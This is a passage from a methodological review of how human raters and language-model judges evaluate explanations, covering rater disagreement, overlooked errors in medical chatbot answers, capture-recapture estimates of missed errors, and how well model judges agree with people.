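Expert judgements can also differ for reasons that are hard to put into words. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that each of nine experts had given business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. Adding an expert's stated criteria to information about their background lowered the model's accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points. When the researchers added the experts' reasoning about examples, accuracy was also lower than with background information alone for seven experts.

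Lin and colleagues conclude that disagreement can reflect real diversity in professional judgement. Their results fit that view but don't establish it. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and their method of inserting the criteria may have worked badly. They also collected the criteria after the experts had given their scores, and they acknowledge that the experts may therefore have been rationalizing. Market size is also much more open to opinion than whether an explanation leaves out a condition.

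A protocol has to turn ratings into a decision, such as whether to publish an explanation or which model to use, but researchers can do this without discarding the disagreement between raters. To judge clarity, they could require that at least 80% of the intended readers find an explanation clear, and report the actual share. To judge correctness, they could settle the final label through adjudication and publish the original ratings beside it. Readers of the study could then see which verdicts were close and apply a different rule.

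### Adjusting scores from written reasons

Raters' written reasons can show whether they disagree about what is wrong with a text or only about how much it matters. If two raters write "doesn't mention the price range" but one gives a 4 and the other a 2, they have found the same error and differ only in how much they mark the text down for it.

Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, tried to correct for differences between raters. Five crowd workers judged whether each answer to a question about a news article was complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing everything. Each worker also explained the label in writing and listed the missing sentences. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the article, the label, the explanation, the missing sentences and a scoring guide, and asked it for a score from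 0 to 100. Under the guide, minor omissions lost 5 to 30 points and major ones at least 40.

Three experts applied the same guide to 145 of the workers' judgements, and the researchers tested GPT-4's scores by comparing them with the experts' averages. They also tried two simpler methods that gave every judgement with the same label the same score.

| Method | Score for "minor" | Score for "major" | Average error, minor | Average error, major | Average error, all labels |
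|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fixed in advance | 70 | 30 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4's average score for each label | 78.6 | 50.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4's score for each judgement | Varies | Varies | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |

The scores based on individual reasons had the lowest error overall, but most of the improvement came from choosing better numbers for the labels. Using GPT-4's average for each label reduced the error from 10.1 to 8.4 points, and using each judgement's own score reduced it only slightly further, to 8.1. For major omissions, the scores fixed in advance were the most accurate. The experts also found major omissions hard to score, with pairs of experts differing by 13 to 22 points on average.

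The numbers assigned to labels can change which answer ranks higher, even when nobody adjusts individual scores. Suppose two workers label one answer "missing minor" and "missing everything", and both label another answer "missing major". With the scores fixed in advance, the first answer does better, averaging 35 against 30. With GPT-4's average for each label, it does worse, at 39.3 against 50.9. A researcher who reports averaged labels without explaining how they became numbers has therefore left out information that affects the result.

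Rescoring didn't make the workers agree more. The average rank correlation between pairs of workers was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they did not want to remove real differences of opinion. But unless GPT-4 failed to correct for them, differences in how harshly the workers scored can't explain much of the disagreement. Researchers can also write the scoring guide after collecting the ratings, which lets them account for errors they hadn't expected. It also lets them choose deductions that favour a particular model, so they should finalise the guide before they find out which model wrote which answer.

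## Errors that raters overlook

Combining ratings cannot reveal an error that every rater missed. To measure how much raters overlook, researchers have to check the ratings against something else, such as a review by other people or a list of suspected errors from a language model. In the studies that have done this, raters missed many errors, even when they knew the subject well.

### Fluent text and expertise

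Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared how experts and lay people rate the same explanations. They took 20 excerpts from conversations in which people had asked a system about an AI model's predictions, such as why it considered someone at high risk of diabetes or whether it would approve a loan. The system had answered with fixed templates. The researchers had an OpenAI model write a second answer to each question, and instructed it to use only the information in the prompt. (The paper calls the model GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.)

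The excerpts covered four kinds of explanation, with five for each. Feature importance shows how strongly each input, such as income, pushed the prediction one way or the other. Counterfactuals describe a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. The other two kinds point to similar cases or to general knowledge about the subject.

Nine experts in AI and 11 lay people from the researchers' personal networks rated the answers. They saw the prediction, the data behind it and both answers in random order, and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Under the guidelines, they were to use only the material provided and treat anything it didn't contain as incorrect, however plausible. Factual correctness therefore meant agreement with the source, so in principle the lay raters had everything they needed to judge it.

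| Rating | Experts, template | Experts, model | Lay raters, template | Lay raters, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| – feature importance | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| – counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| – similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
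| – general knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

Experts and lay raters both found the model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. But the experts rated the model's answers less factually correct, at 3.82 against 4.54 for the templates. The lay raters gave the model's answers 3.79 for factual correctness and the templates 3.59, a difference that was not statistically significant.

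Feustel and colleagues see this as a sign that lay people trust fluent text too much, but the table only partly supports that. Lay people and experts gave the model's answers almost the same average score for factual correctness, and differed mainly over the templates, which the experts scored nearly a point higher. The templates took their content from the system's own data, so the experts were probably right. The researchers acknowledge that the templates were sometimes technical and unpolished, so lay raters may have marked down accurate answers because they read badly.

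Feature importance is the exception. Here the experts gave the model's answers only 2.35, while the lay raters gave them 3.29 and still tended to prefer them to the templates. The researchers attribute the errors to the bar charts, whose axis they had flipped so that positive bars always pointed towards a good outcome. They had explained this in the prompt, but the model sometimes still read the charts the usual way. Such a mistake could present a point in an applicant's favour as a point against them, in a sentence that reads well.

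The study is small, and the experts' 2.35 comes from just 20 ratings of five answers. Some charts failed to appear, and a faulty form let raters skip questions. The researchers brought in extra raters to fill the gaps, but only three experts and four lay people rated all 20 excerpts. The significance tests assume the ratings are independent, although each person rated many answers, so the differences are less certain than the tests suggest.

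Raters hardly agreed about factual correctness. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02 for the experts and 0.04 for the lay raters, even though the researchers computed it from the three most consistent raters in each group. For usefulness, alpha was 0.56 for the experts and 0.42 for the lay raters. The experts agreed most about the correctness of feature importance explanations, with an alpha of 0.30, perhaps because those errors were more obvious. Experts can therefore give faulty explanations lower scores as a group while disagreeing about which explanations are faulty. A study with a single expert has little protection against that expert's oversights.

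### Reviewing what the first raters passed

Cecil and Freedman studied overlooked errors on a larger scale. They started with 541 chatbot answers to questions that patients or parents might ask about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of the answers, they had told the chatbot to insert a factual error. In the last stage of the study, 114 passages each went to two experts from a larger group. The medical experts' alpha of 0.05 comes from this stage.

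Twenty people did the first round of rating: eight medical professionals, six students training for medical careers and six AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole and then judged it passage by passage. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical professionals could rely on their own knowledge.

These raters seldom reported errors, and when one did, others often disagreed, so their agreement was low (alpha of about 0.15). At least two people rated each of 1,741 passages that contained claims. The raters disagreed on 402 passages and unanimously reported an error in only six.

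The researchers then had GPT-5 look for errors in the same material, and put together a pool of 834 passages for review.

| Why the passage was in the pool | Passages |
|---|---|
| First-pass raters disagreed with each other | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 reported an error | 389 |
| The chatbot should have inserted an error, but nobody reported one | 35 |
| First-pass raters reported an error and GPT-5 did not | 8 |

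A group of 21 medical experts and a group of 156 fact-checkers each reviewed the whole pool. The experts relied on their own knowledge and on comments from the first-pass raters and GPT-5, without being told the source of each comment. The fact-checkers also had to look for published evidence. The experts found errors in 692 passages (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%).

Cecil and Freedman compared each first-pass verdict with the medical experts' verdict on the same passage, giving every passage equal weight. In 70% of these comparisons, the first-pass rater accepted a passage in which the medical expert found an error. The opposite happened in less than 3%. With the fact-checkers, the figure for overlooked errors was 64%.

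Many of these errors were easy to miss because most of the surrounding text was correct. One parent asked about a teenager's greasy stools, and the chatbot listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as possible causes. A medical expert saw nothing wrong until they read GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis typically doesn't cause greasy stools. The expert then wrote "I was initially wrong" and changed their verdict.

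### Why 70% is not the share of errors that people miss

Nearly every passage was in the pool because people had disagreed about it. The pool was therefore not a random sample, and raters had probably made mistakes on many of the passages.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages contain an error. A rater reports 60 of the errors and wrongly flags 10 good passages, and a second check then judges every passage correctly. The rater and the second check disagree on 50 passages, and in 40 of those, or 80%, the rater overlooked an error. But the rater missed only 40% of the errors and wrongly passed only 4% of all passages.

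In passages with at least two raters, a typical first-pass rater found 21% of the known errors when the medical experts settled the disputed cases and 20% when the fact-checkers did. The raters' reports were much more reliable, and the medical experts' labels confirmed 87% of them. When raters miss most errors but are usually right about the ones they report, it is better to pool their findings and check them than to take a majority vote.

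Even the 21% could be too high or too low. Reviewers did not check passages that both GPT-5 and all the first-pass raters had passed, except for the 35 that should have contained an inserted error. If the unchecked passages contain errors, first-pass raters found less than 21% of the total.

However, the reviewers may have accepted some reported errors too readily. The survey told them from the start that some earlier reviewers had noticed issues. Medical experts who found no error, or couldn't tell, were then asked a question that began "Assuming the comments are correct". This question raised the share of verdicts that reported an error from 65% to 85%, but experts who have to assume that a comment is correct can hardly confirm it independently.

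The reviewers also counted some errors that the first-pass raters didn't have to look for. The first-pass guidelines excluded reference checking, while the medical experts' instructions listed nonexistent publications as an example of a minor error. Such differences can't explain everything, because the medical experts had already reported an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding in 35% of their verdicts before they answered the question about the comments.

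The reviewers also made mistakes. One chatbot answer included the claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue. A fact-checker found no evidence for this and judged it a fabrication, but a medical expert considered it a possible complication. Fact-checkers and medical experts gave different verdicts in 27% of comparisons.

### Knowing the subject and checking the text

Among the first-pass raters, the medical professionals found the smallest share of errors.

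| First-pass raters | Share of errors found | Share of reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% |
| Students in medical training | 22% | 89% |
| Medical professionals | 12% | 80% |

These figures use the medical experts' labels as the standard. The groups rated different passages, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But Cecil and Freedman suggest that the professionals may have relied on memory while the others had to look things up, which would plausibly explain the result. In Feustel and colleagues' study, by contrast, experts and lay people had the same material in front of them, and experts were better at spotting misread charts. Expertise helps people recognize errors when they look closely, but it may also make them feel that they don't need to check.

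Overall ratings were even less sensitive to errors than ratings of single passages. The correlation between an answer's overall accuracy score and its share of faulty passages was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse linear relationship. Even when an answer had only one or two passages and all of them were faulty, the most common overall rating was still the highest one, "accurate". A single correctness score for a long explanation could hide errors in the same way, which is a good reason to have raters judge the explanation passage by passage.

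### When missing errors make a good detector look bad

Overlooked errors also distort the evaluation of error-finding programs, because when a program finds an error that raters missed, researchers count it as a false alarm. Cecil and Freedman scored the same GPT-5 reports against three sets of labels, measuring precision (the share of GPT-5's reports that the labels confirm) and recall (the share of labelled errors that GPT-5 reported).

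| Labels used as the standard | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only passages on which all first-pass raters agreed | 2% | 83% |
| The same, with disputed passages settled by medical experts | 90% | 71% |
| The same, with disputed passages settled by fact-checkers | 90% | 80% |

The first-pass labels marked only six errors. GPT-5 found five of them, but it also reported well over a hundred others, all of which counted against it. A researcher who had only these labels would have concluded that GPT-5 was useless for the task. When people reviewed its reports, they found that most were right.

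The revised labels probably make GPT-5 look a little better than it is, because people chose which passages to review partly based on its own reports. When the researchers ran it again with the same instructions, its median precision against the medical experts' labels was 82% and its median recall 67%. Some of the new reports were about passages that nobody had reviewed, so those reports counted as false alarms even if they were right.

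The researchers found a similar pattern in MedExpert, a collection of chatbot answers in which experts had already marked factual errors. GPT-5 flagged 65 passages that those experts had not marked, and new medical experts confirmed errors in 51 of them. One passage called bleeding after amniocentesis (a test of the fluid around a fetus) normal, when it can be a warning sign. Another said that the patient's feet are usually in stirrups during the test, which is wrong but harmless. The new experts used a broader definition of error than the original ones, so not all 51 were oversights.

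These figures don't apply directly to explanations of rules, because the medical raters were reading long answers and had no source that contained all the relevant facts. A rater comparing a one-sentence explanation with a three-atom rule has a much easier job and should miss a smaller share of errors. Explanations of diagnoses or treatments are far more like the answers in this study, because raters need outside knowledge to check them.

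### Summaries that had passed as consistent

People also overlook errors when they have the whole source. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) re-examined summaries of news articles from the DeFacto dataset. Earlier annotators had labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article and explained what was wrong with the inconsistent ones. A rater can check every statement in a summary against the source, as with explanations of rules or programs.

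The researchers had a language model suggest possible errors, including doubtful ones, and then checked the suggestions themselves. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had labelled consistent, 128 (26%) contained errors. The researchers also found new errors in summaries that the annotators had already labelled inconsistent. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

One of the inconsistent summaries reported that the darts player Martin Durrant had won his first BDO world title by beating "Australia's Scott Noppert". The original annotator noted that the article didn't mention the BDO, the organization behind the title, but not that it also left out Noppert's nationality. The annotator may have stopped looking after finding one error. Details like this are also easy to miss because nothing in the source contradicts them. A rater could overlook "a luxury resort in the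 Maldives" in an explanation of the Luxury Resort rule for the same reason.

Some of the 26% may reflect stricter standards rather than oversight. Two people who each checked the same 150 examples agreed on 88% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.73). The researchers also dropped 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real. Their totals imply that 88 of these were among the 500 labelled consistent. If all 88 contained errors, the 26% would rise to 43%. Peisakhovsky and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some errors too.

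Explanations that serve as reference answers can have similar problems. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 people who worked in AI about explanations of why social media posts were or weren't abusive. The researchers had assembled reference explanations from existing annotations, for example by listing the hateful words in a post. Participants did not accept 38.55% of these as good explanations. This is weaker evidence of overlooked errors than the summaries provide, because a list of words can be accurate and still explain very little. The participants also agreed with each other only moderately, with an alpha of 0.38. Still, the result shows that later readers can disapprove of explanations used as reference answers.

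### Giving raters a list of errors to look for

If raters miss errors because they don't think to look for them, a checklist should help. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tried this with ten scientists and engineers in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. Each chose three papers they had written, and so knew very well, and wrote 12 questions about them. A system built on Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small model from 2023, retrieved passages from the papers and answered the questions.

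The ten scientists first read the answers and commented freely on anything wrong. They then went through a list of about 30 questions based on types of error the researchers had identified earlier with other experts. The table shows how many scientists reported some of these errors at each stage. The figures for the list seem to cover only problems that a scientist hadn't already mentioned.

| Error | Reading freely | With the list |
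|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Got details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Was wordy or repetitive | 8 | 0 |
| Left out references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The list made the biggest difference for citations. The model had invented authors, dates, journals and other details, but hardly anyone noticed during the free reading. One scientist noticed only because their own name was wrong. Eight scientists reported mistakes when answering the list's question about whether all the information in each citation was correct. The paper's text names only five of them, so the exact number is uncertain, but even five would be a large increase.

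Raters only need to think of checking a citation and have the patience to look it up. The scientists had carefully checked numbers, equations and technical terms, which probably mattered more to them. The list added little for these errors because the scientists had already found them.

Every scientist read freely first and used the list afterwards, so the study can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of a second reading. Some might have noticed the bad citations on a second reading anyway. Fatigue could have had the opposite effect, since the scientists found the list tiring and may have missed errors towards the end of a two-hour session. Martin-Boyle and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the list by having half the scientists read the answers twice without it. They also had no complete record of the errors in the answers, so nobody knows how many the scientists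 missed both times.

A list of questions can also draw raters' attention away from errors it doesn't cover. While reading freely, some scientists noticed invented equations, invented technical properties and false statements about general science, none of which had its own question on the list. This is a good reason to have raters read freely before they see any list.

A checklist for explanations of rules could be much shorter. Raters might check whether the explanation states every condition, keeps the direction of the rule, gives each variable the right type and adds anything that the rule doesn't contain. Answering only four questions would tire raters less, and checking the direction would reveal reversed rules, which don't show up in the counts of missed and invented elements.

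### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Reviews and checklists reveal some overlooked errors, but others may remain. When two raters work separately, researchers can use the number of errors both found to estimate the number both missed. Suppose one rater finds six errors in an explanation, another finds five, and three are the same. The second rater has found half of the first rater's errors. If the second rater has also found half of all the errors, there are about ten in total. Together the raters have found eight different errors, so about two remain.

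This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks. According to Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, it goes back to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. The mathematician George Pólya applied it to proofreaders in 1975, as Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, recounts. If two raters find a and b errors, of which c are the same, the estimates are

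$$\text{total} \approx \frac{ab}{c}, \qquad \text{found by neither} \approx \frac{(a-c)(b-c)}{c}.$$

Plus Magazine's *Independence Day* (2003) gives a short derivation. Let T be the true number of errors, and let the raters find shares p and q of them. On average, they find pT and qT errors. If they work independently, they have pqT in common. Then

$$\frac{ab}{c} = \frac{pT \times qT}{pqT} = T.$$

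The shares p and q cancel out, so researchers don't need to know how good either rater is.

Capture-recapture requires knowing which errors both raters found, so the average counts that Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li published are not enough. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the method needs the number of defects found by both inspectors, and it develops other methods for inspectors who report only totals.

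The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- Researchers can tell when two raters have reported the same error. If one writes "no price range" and the other "incomplete", it may be unclear whether they mean the same thing.
- Every reported error is real. If one of the three errors that only the first rater found was a false alarm, the estimate would drop from 10 to 8.3.
- The raters work independently, so neither sees the other's findings.
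- All errors are equally easy to find.

Even when all four hold, small numbers make the result unreliable. If there are ten errors and one rater finds six at random while the other finds five, they will have three in common only 48% of the time. Another 48% of the time they will have two or four in common, which would give estimates of 15 or 7.5. If two raters have none in common, the formula divides by zero. Adding up the findings from many explanations is therefore better than estimating a total for each one. Statisticians have proposed adjustments for small numbers, but Webster and Kemp show that widely used ones often give estimates that are too low.

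The least realistic assumption is that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose a set of explanations contains ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and a rater has a 90% chance of finding each obvious error and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, two independent raters would each find 10 errors, of which 8.2 would be found by both, and together they would miss 8.2 of the 20.

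| Errors | Actual number | Found by each rater | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| Subtle | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| All | 20 | 10 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The formula gives a total of 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12. The raters have found 11.8 different errors, so the estimate suggests that less than one remains, but about eight do. Both raters find the obvious errors, so their findings overlap heavily and their search looks thorough. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that conclusions can be "extremely misleading" if some misprints are harder to detect than others. *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, from Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that digitizes books, also notes that Pólya's formula underestimates the number of remaining errors in this case.

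Researchers can reduce this problem by estimating each kind of error separately. In the example, the formula would give the right total of ten for each group. But researchers would have to know which kinds of error are subtle, and with only 0.1 shared findings expected in the subtle group, they would need much more data to get any estimate.

Separate estimates don't help with errors that neither rater can find. If both raters misunderstand the arrow in a rule, neither will report a reversed explanation, and their lists will look as if no explanation were reversed. In Cecil and Freedman's pool, neither the first-pass raters nor GPT-5 reported anything wrong with 35 passages that should have contained an inserted error. Some of these passages may contain errors that neither the raters nor GPT-5 could find. Others may be correct, because a chatbot told to insert an error doesn't always do so.

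Raters with different specialities cause the opposite problem. If one looks mainly for missing conditions and the other mainly for invented details, their findings will overlap little, and the estimate will be too high even if together they have found nearly everything.

Planting errors is a more direct way to look for shared blind spots. Researchers could take 20 explanations known to be correct, reverse the rule in some, remove a condition from others, and mix them in with the rest. If raters caught 12 of the 20 planted errors (60%) and reported 30 real ones, there would be about 50 real errors in all, provided that planted errors were as hard to find as real ones. If raters missed every reversed rule, that would reveal a blind spot that comparing their lists could not. However, the method can only test for the kinds of errors that researchers think to plant.

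## Language models as additional raters

Researchers who can't afford enough human raters often have a language model rate explanations too. A model used this way is usually called a model judge. Kasner and colleagues estimate that crowd workers cost about $500 to mark the errors in 1,000 texts, while OpenAI's o3-mini costs $3.60. To check a model judge's ratings, researchers have people rate some of the same explanations and measure how well the two sets of ratings agree.

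### Giving people and the judge the same task

Comparing human raters with a model judge is only fair if both work from the same material. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li gave both their raters and their judge the rule, an instance of it, the types of its variables and the explanation. They compared only correctness scores, because they considered clarity highly subjective. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), the human raters got exactly the same prompt as the judge and couldn't see the judge's labels.

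People who see a language model's answer first may go along with it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 decided which points two explanations of the same document had in common, and two annotators checked its work on 32 documents. The annotators started from Claude's groupings, so their approval shows that the groupings were acceptable, but not that people would have reached them independently.

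Researchers also need to validate the label they report. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that a judge can get most of its small decisions right and still combine them into a wrong label. If a label depends on five independent decisions and the judge gets each right 95% of the time, it will get all five right only 77% of the time.

A language model judge may agree with people well on one quality but less well on another. In *SimXAI* (2026), a judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether an answer matched the output of an explanation tool. In one of the two subject areas, agreement fell to 76.6% on whether a user's question depended on the earlier conversation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) dropped one of its scores as an official measure because the judges'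 agreement with people was too low (kappa 0.48).

### How Rule2Text's judge reaches a score

Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li's longer paper describes a judge built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and prompted to assess the explanation, not to write its own. A judge that first wrote "High-end accommodation is a luxury resort" might treat that sentence as the right answer and mark down an explanation that had the direction of the rule right.

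Before giving a score, the judge had to answer checkable questions, such as "Do all variable entities stated in the rule appear in the explanation?", and name any missing entities. These questions were meant to make the judge compare the explanation with the rule instead of relying on a general impression.

The prompt also described what each score meant and included three explanations with their scores. Without such guidance, a judge might give a 4 where people would give a 3. The judge scored every explanation three times because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. The researchers averaged the three scores but did not report how much they varied. Repeated scoring can reveal unstable scores, but it can't reveal an error the judge makes every time, such as misreading a long relation label.

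Asking a language model questions before it scores a text helps only if its answers affect the score. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) tested this in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* with three models that listed a text's errors and then scored it. The researchers edited the lists and had the models score the texts again. In a representative set of results, deleting all but one of the listed errors changed only 32–37% of the scores. Adding an error that supposedly ruined the whole text changed 19–71% of them, depending on the model and the texts.

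The judges could still see the text, so they may sometimes have been right to ignore a false entry or to count a deleted error. But the results suggest that the errors a judge lists may not be the reason for its score. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the score from the list. Terentowicz and colleagues mention an existing method that does so, although its scores follow human ratings less closely. For rules, researchers could calculate coverage directly from the judge's yes-or-no answers.

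### How closely the judge matched people

In their earlier short paper, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li had two models judge explanations that those models had written in phase 3. The table gives the rank correlation between each judge's correctness scores and the average human scores.

| Judge | Explanations by GPT-4o mini | Explanations by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 0.43 |

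Both judges did worse on Gemini's explanations. One likely reason is that people rated these explanations 4.67 out of 5 on average, which left few differences to detect. The researchers also rounded the human averages to whole numbers, so an explanation with scores of 5, 5 and 4 tied with one that got three 5s.

In the longer paper, the correlation for the Gemini judge was 0.69 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59. The new prompt may have helped, but the researchers also stopped rounding, averaged three scores from the judge, and used explanations from phases 2 and 3. Phase 2 included weaker explanations by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a wider range of quality makes a high correlation easier to get.

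Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, report almost the same correlation, 0.693, for a language model judging charts and other explanations of predictions. The model rated eight qualities, including faithfulness, but it could not assess faithfulness any better than human raters can, so its agreement with people is no evidence that the explanations were faithful.

### When the human scores are noisy

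A correlation of 0.69 could be excellent or mediocre, depending on how well people agree with each other. Suppose that each rater's score is the true score plus independent random error, and that any two raters' scores have a correlation of r. Even a judge that always gave the true score would have a correlation with the average of k raters of only

$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}.$$

With three raters and r = 0.3, this limit is 0.75, and a judge at 0.69 would be close to perfect. With r = 0.8, the limit is 0.96, and most of the gap between 0.69 and 1 would come from the judge's errors. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li don't report how well their raters agreed on correctness, so their result could fit either case.

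Other studies report how closely their human raters agreed. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators' scores for comprehensiveness had an alpha of 0.09. If the correlation between pairs of annotators were that low, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with their average scores. The three model judges had correlations of 0.16 to 0.33, which is weak, but less weak than it looks given that limit. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, the average correlation between pairs of nine human raters was 0.967, so human noise could explain little of a judge's disagreement with them.

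Researchers often consider a language model judge good enough if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the corresponding figures for the hardest label were 0.52 and 0.54. The first result is better evidence for the judge, because the standard is easier to meet when people often disagree with each other.

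If two human raters' scores correlate at 0.5, a perfect judge's scores would correlate with a single rater's at 0.71, because only the rater's scores contain errors. A judge that reaches only 0.5 is about as noisy as a person, unless it shares people's mistakes, in which case it is less accurate than the correlation suggests. A judge can also be more accurate than its agreement with people suggests. For example, GPT-5's reports of errors in medical answers counted as false alarms until reviewers confirmed most of them.

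Galvan-Sosa and colleagues compared six models when choosing a third evaluator for Rubrik. Their lenient agreement measure favoured Command R+, which nearly always answered "justification", so they added a stricter measure that penalized overuse of one label. On that measure, GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.48, and Command R+ scored lowest, at 0.35.

GPT-4o then evaluated another 4,140 explanations without human evaluators. But it also overused the label "justification", though less severely. Of the 920 explanations that it and the two people had all labeled, it had called 685 justifications, compared with 406 and 229 for the two people. Its labels for the other 4,140 probably include too many justifications by human standards.

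### Models, experts and crowd workers on the same texts

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ran a much broader comparison in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text is about taxes, and drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 language models labelled every text with identical instructions. The table shows average alphas and leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model.

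| Tasks | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. On the tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched the third person on about 89% of texts when the other two people chose the same label, and on 66% when they disagreed. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who labeled some of the texts and agreed with the three researchers less than the models did.

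Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human labels for their quality. That is plausible for these tasks, but the human labels were a modest standard for comparison. The three people had no training on the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, so that they would have only the information the models had. Deciding what a text is about also leaves more room for interpretation than checking whether an explanation gets a rule right.

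In Nakamura and colleagues' study, clearer instructions for one task raised agreement between people from about 0.27 to 0.64 and brought several models up to 0.54 or more, although two small models got worse. They also suggest having several models label everything and sending the texts on which they disagree to people. Both methods would work for explanations too, but people should also check some explanations on which the models agree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies, so several model judges should not be treated as independent raters.

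### Marking errors and checking numbers

Models and people can be about equally accurate and still find different errors. Kasner and colleagues had six models mark errors in texts based on data, and propaganda techniques in news articles. The researchers checked a sample of 216 marks without knowing which model had made them, and judged 49.5% correct, compared with 45.3% of the crowd workers' marks. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because the crowd workers marked only the texts based on data and the models did worse on propaganda.

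Yet the models' correct marks overlapped little with the people's. Only 24% of the marked text coincided with a human mark in the same category, or 51% regardless of category. This is a good reason to pool a judge's findings with people's. Each finding also needs checking, because about half of the models' marks and about half of the people's were not fully correct. Some models marked harmless rounding as misleading, and one marked a passage as an error but wrote in its reason that the passage agreed with the data.

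The instructions mattered here too. Without detailed guidelines, the overlap score (F₁) between Llama 3.3's marks and the researchers' own fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Telling the model to reason step by step also lowered the score, to 0.09, because its reasoning led it to dismiss errors instead of reporting them. Step-by-step questions like those in Rule2Text therefore need testing with each judge.

Researchers can avoid noisy human ratings by making explanations whose errors they already know. Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) did this in *TSQueryBench* for 500 artificial series of numbers. In one series, the value jumped from 16.17 to 89.20, an increase of about 452%. The correct explanation gave the right place and size of the jump, the partly correct one gave the increase as 470%, and the incorrect one denied that anything significant had happened. Six models saw the numbers but no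 reference explanation. They wrote their own explanations, picked the best of the researchers' three, and labelled each of those three separately.

| Model | Wrote a correct explanation | Picked the best of three | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
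| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge such explanations much more reliably than they write them, but guessing would give 33% in the last two columns and close to nothing in the first. The incorrect explanations also had a wordy, hedging style. A judge that recognized only that style and guessed between the other two labels would get 67%, and only Qwen beat that. The results for picking the best explanation are stronger evidence, because the same method would give 50%, and three models did much better. These are small or older models, so the test shows more about what can go wrong than about how well the best current judges perform.

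### When a model judges its own text

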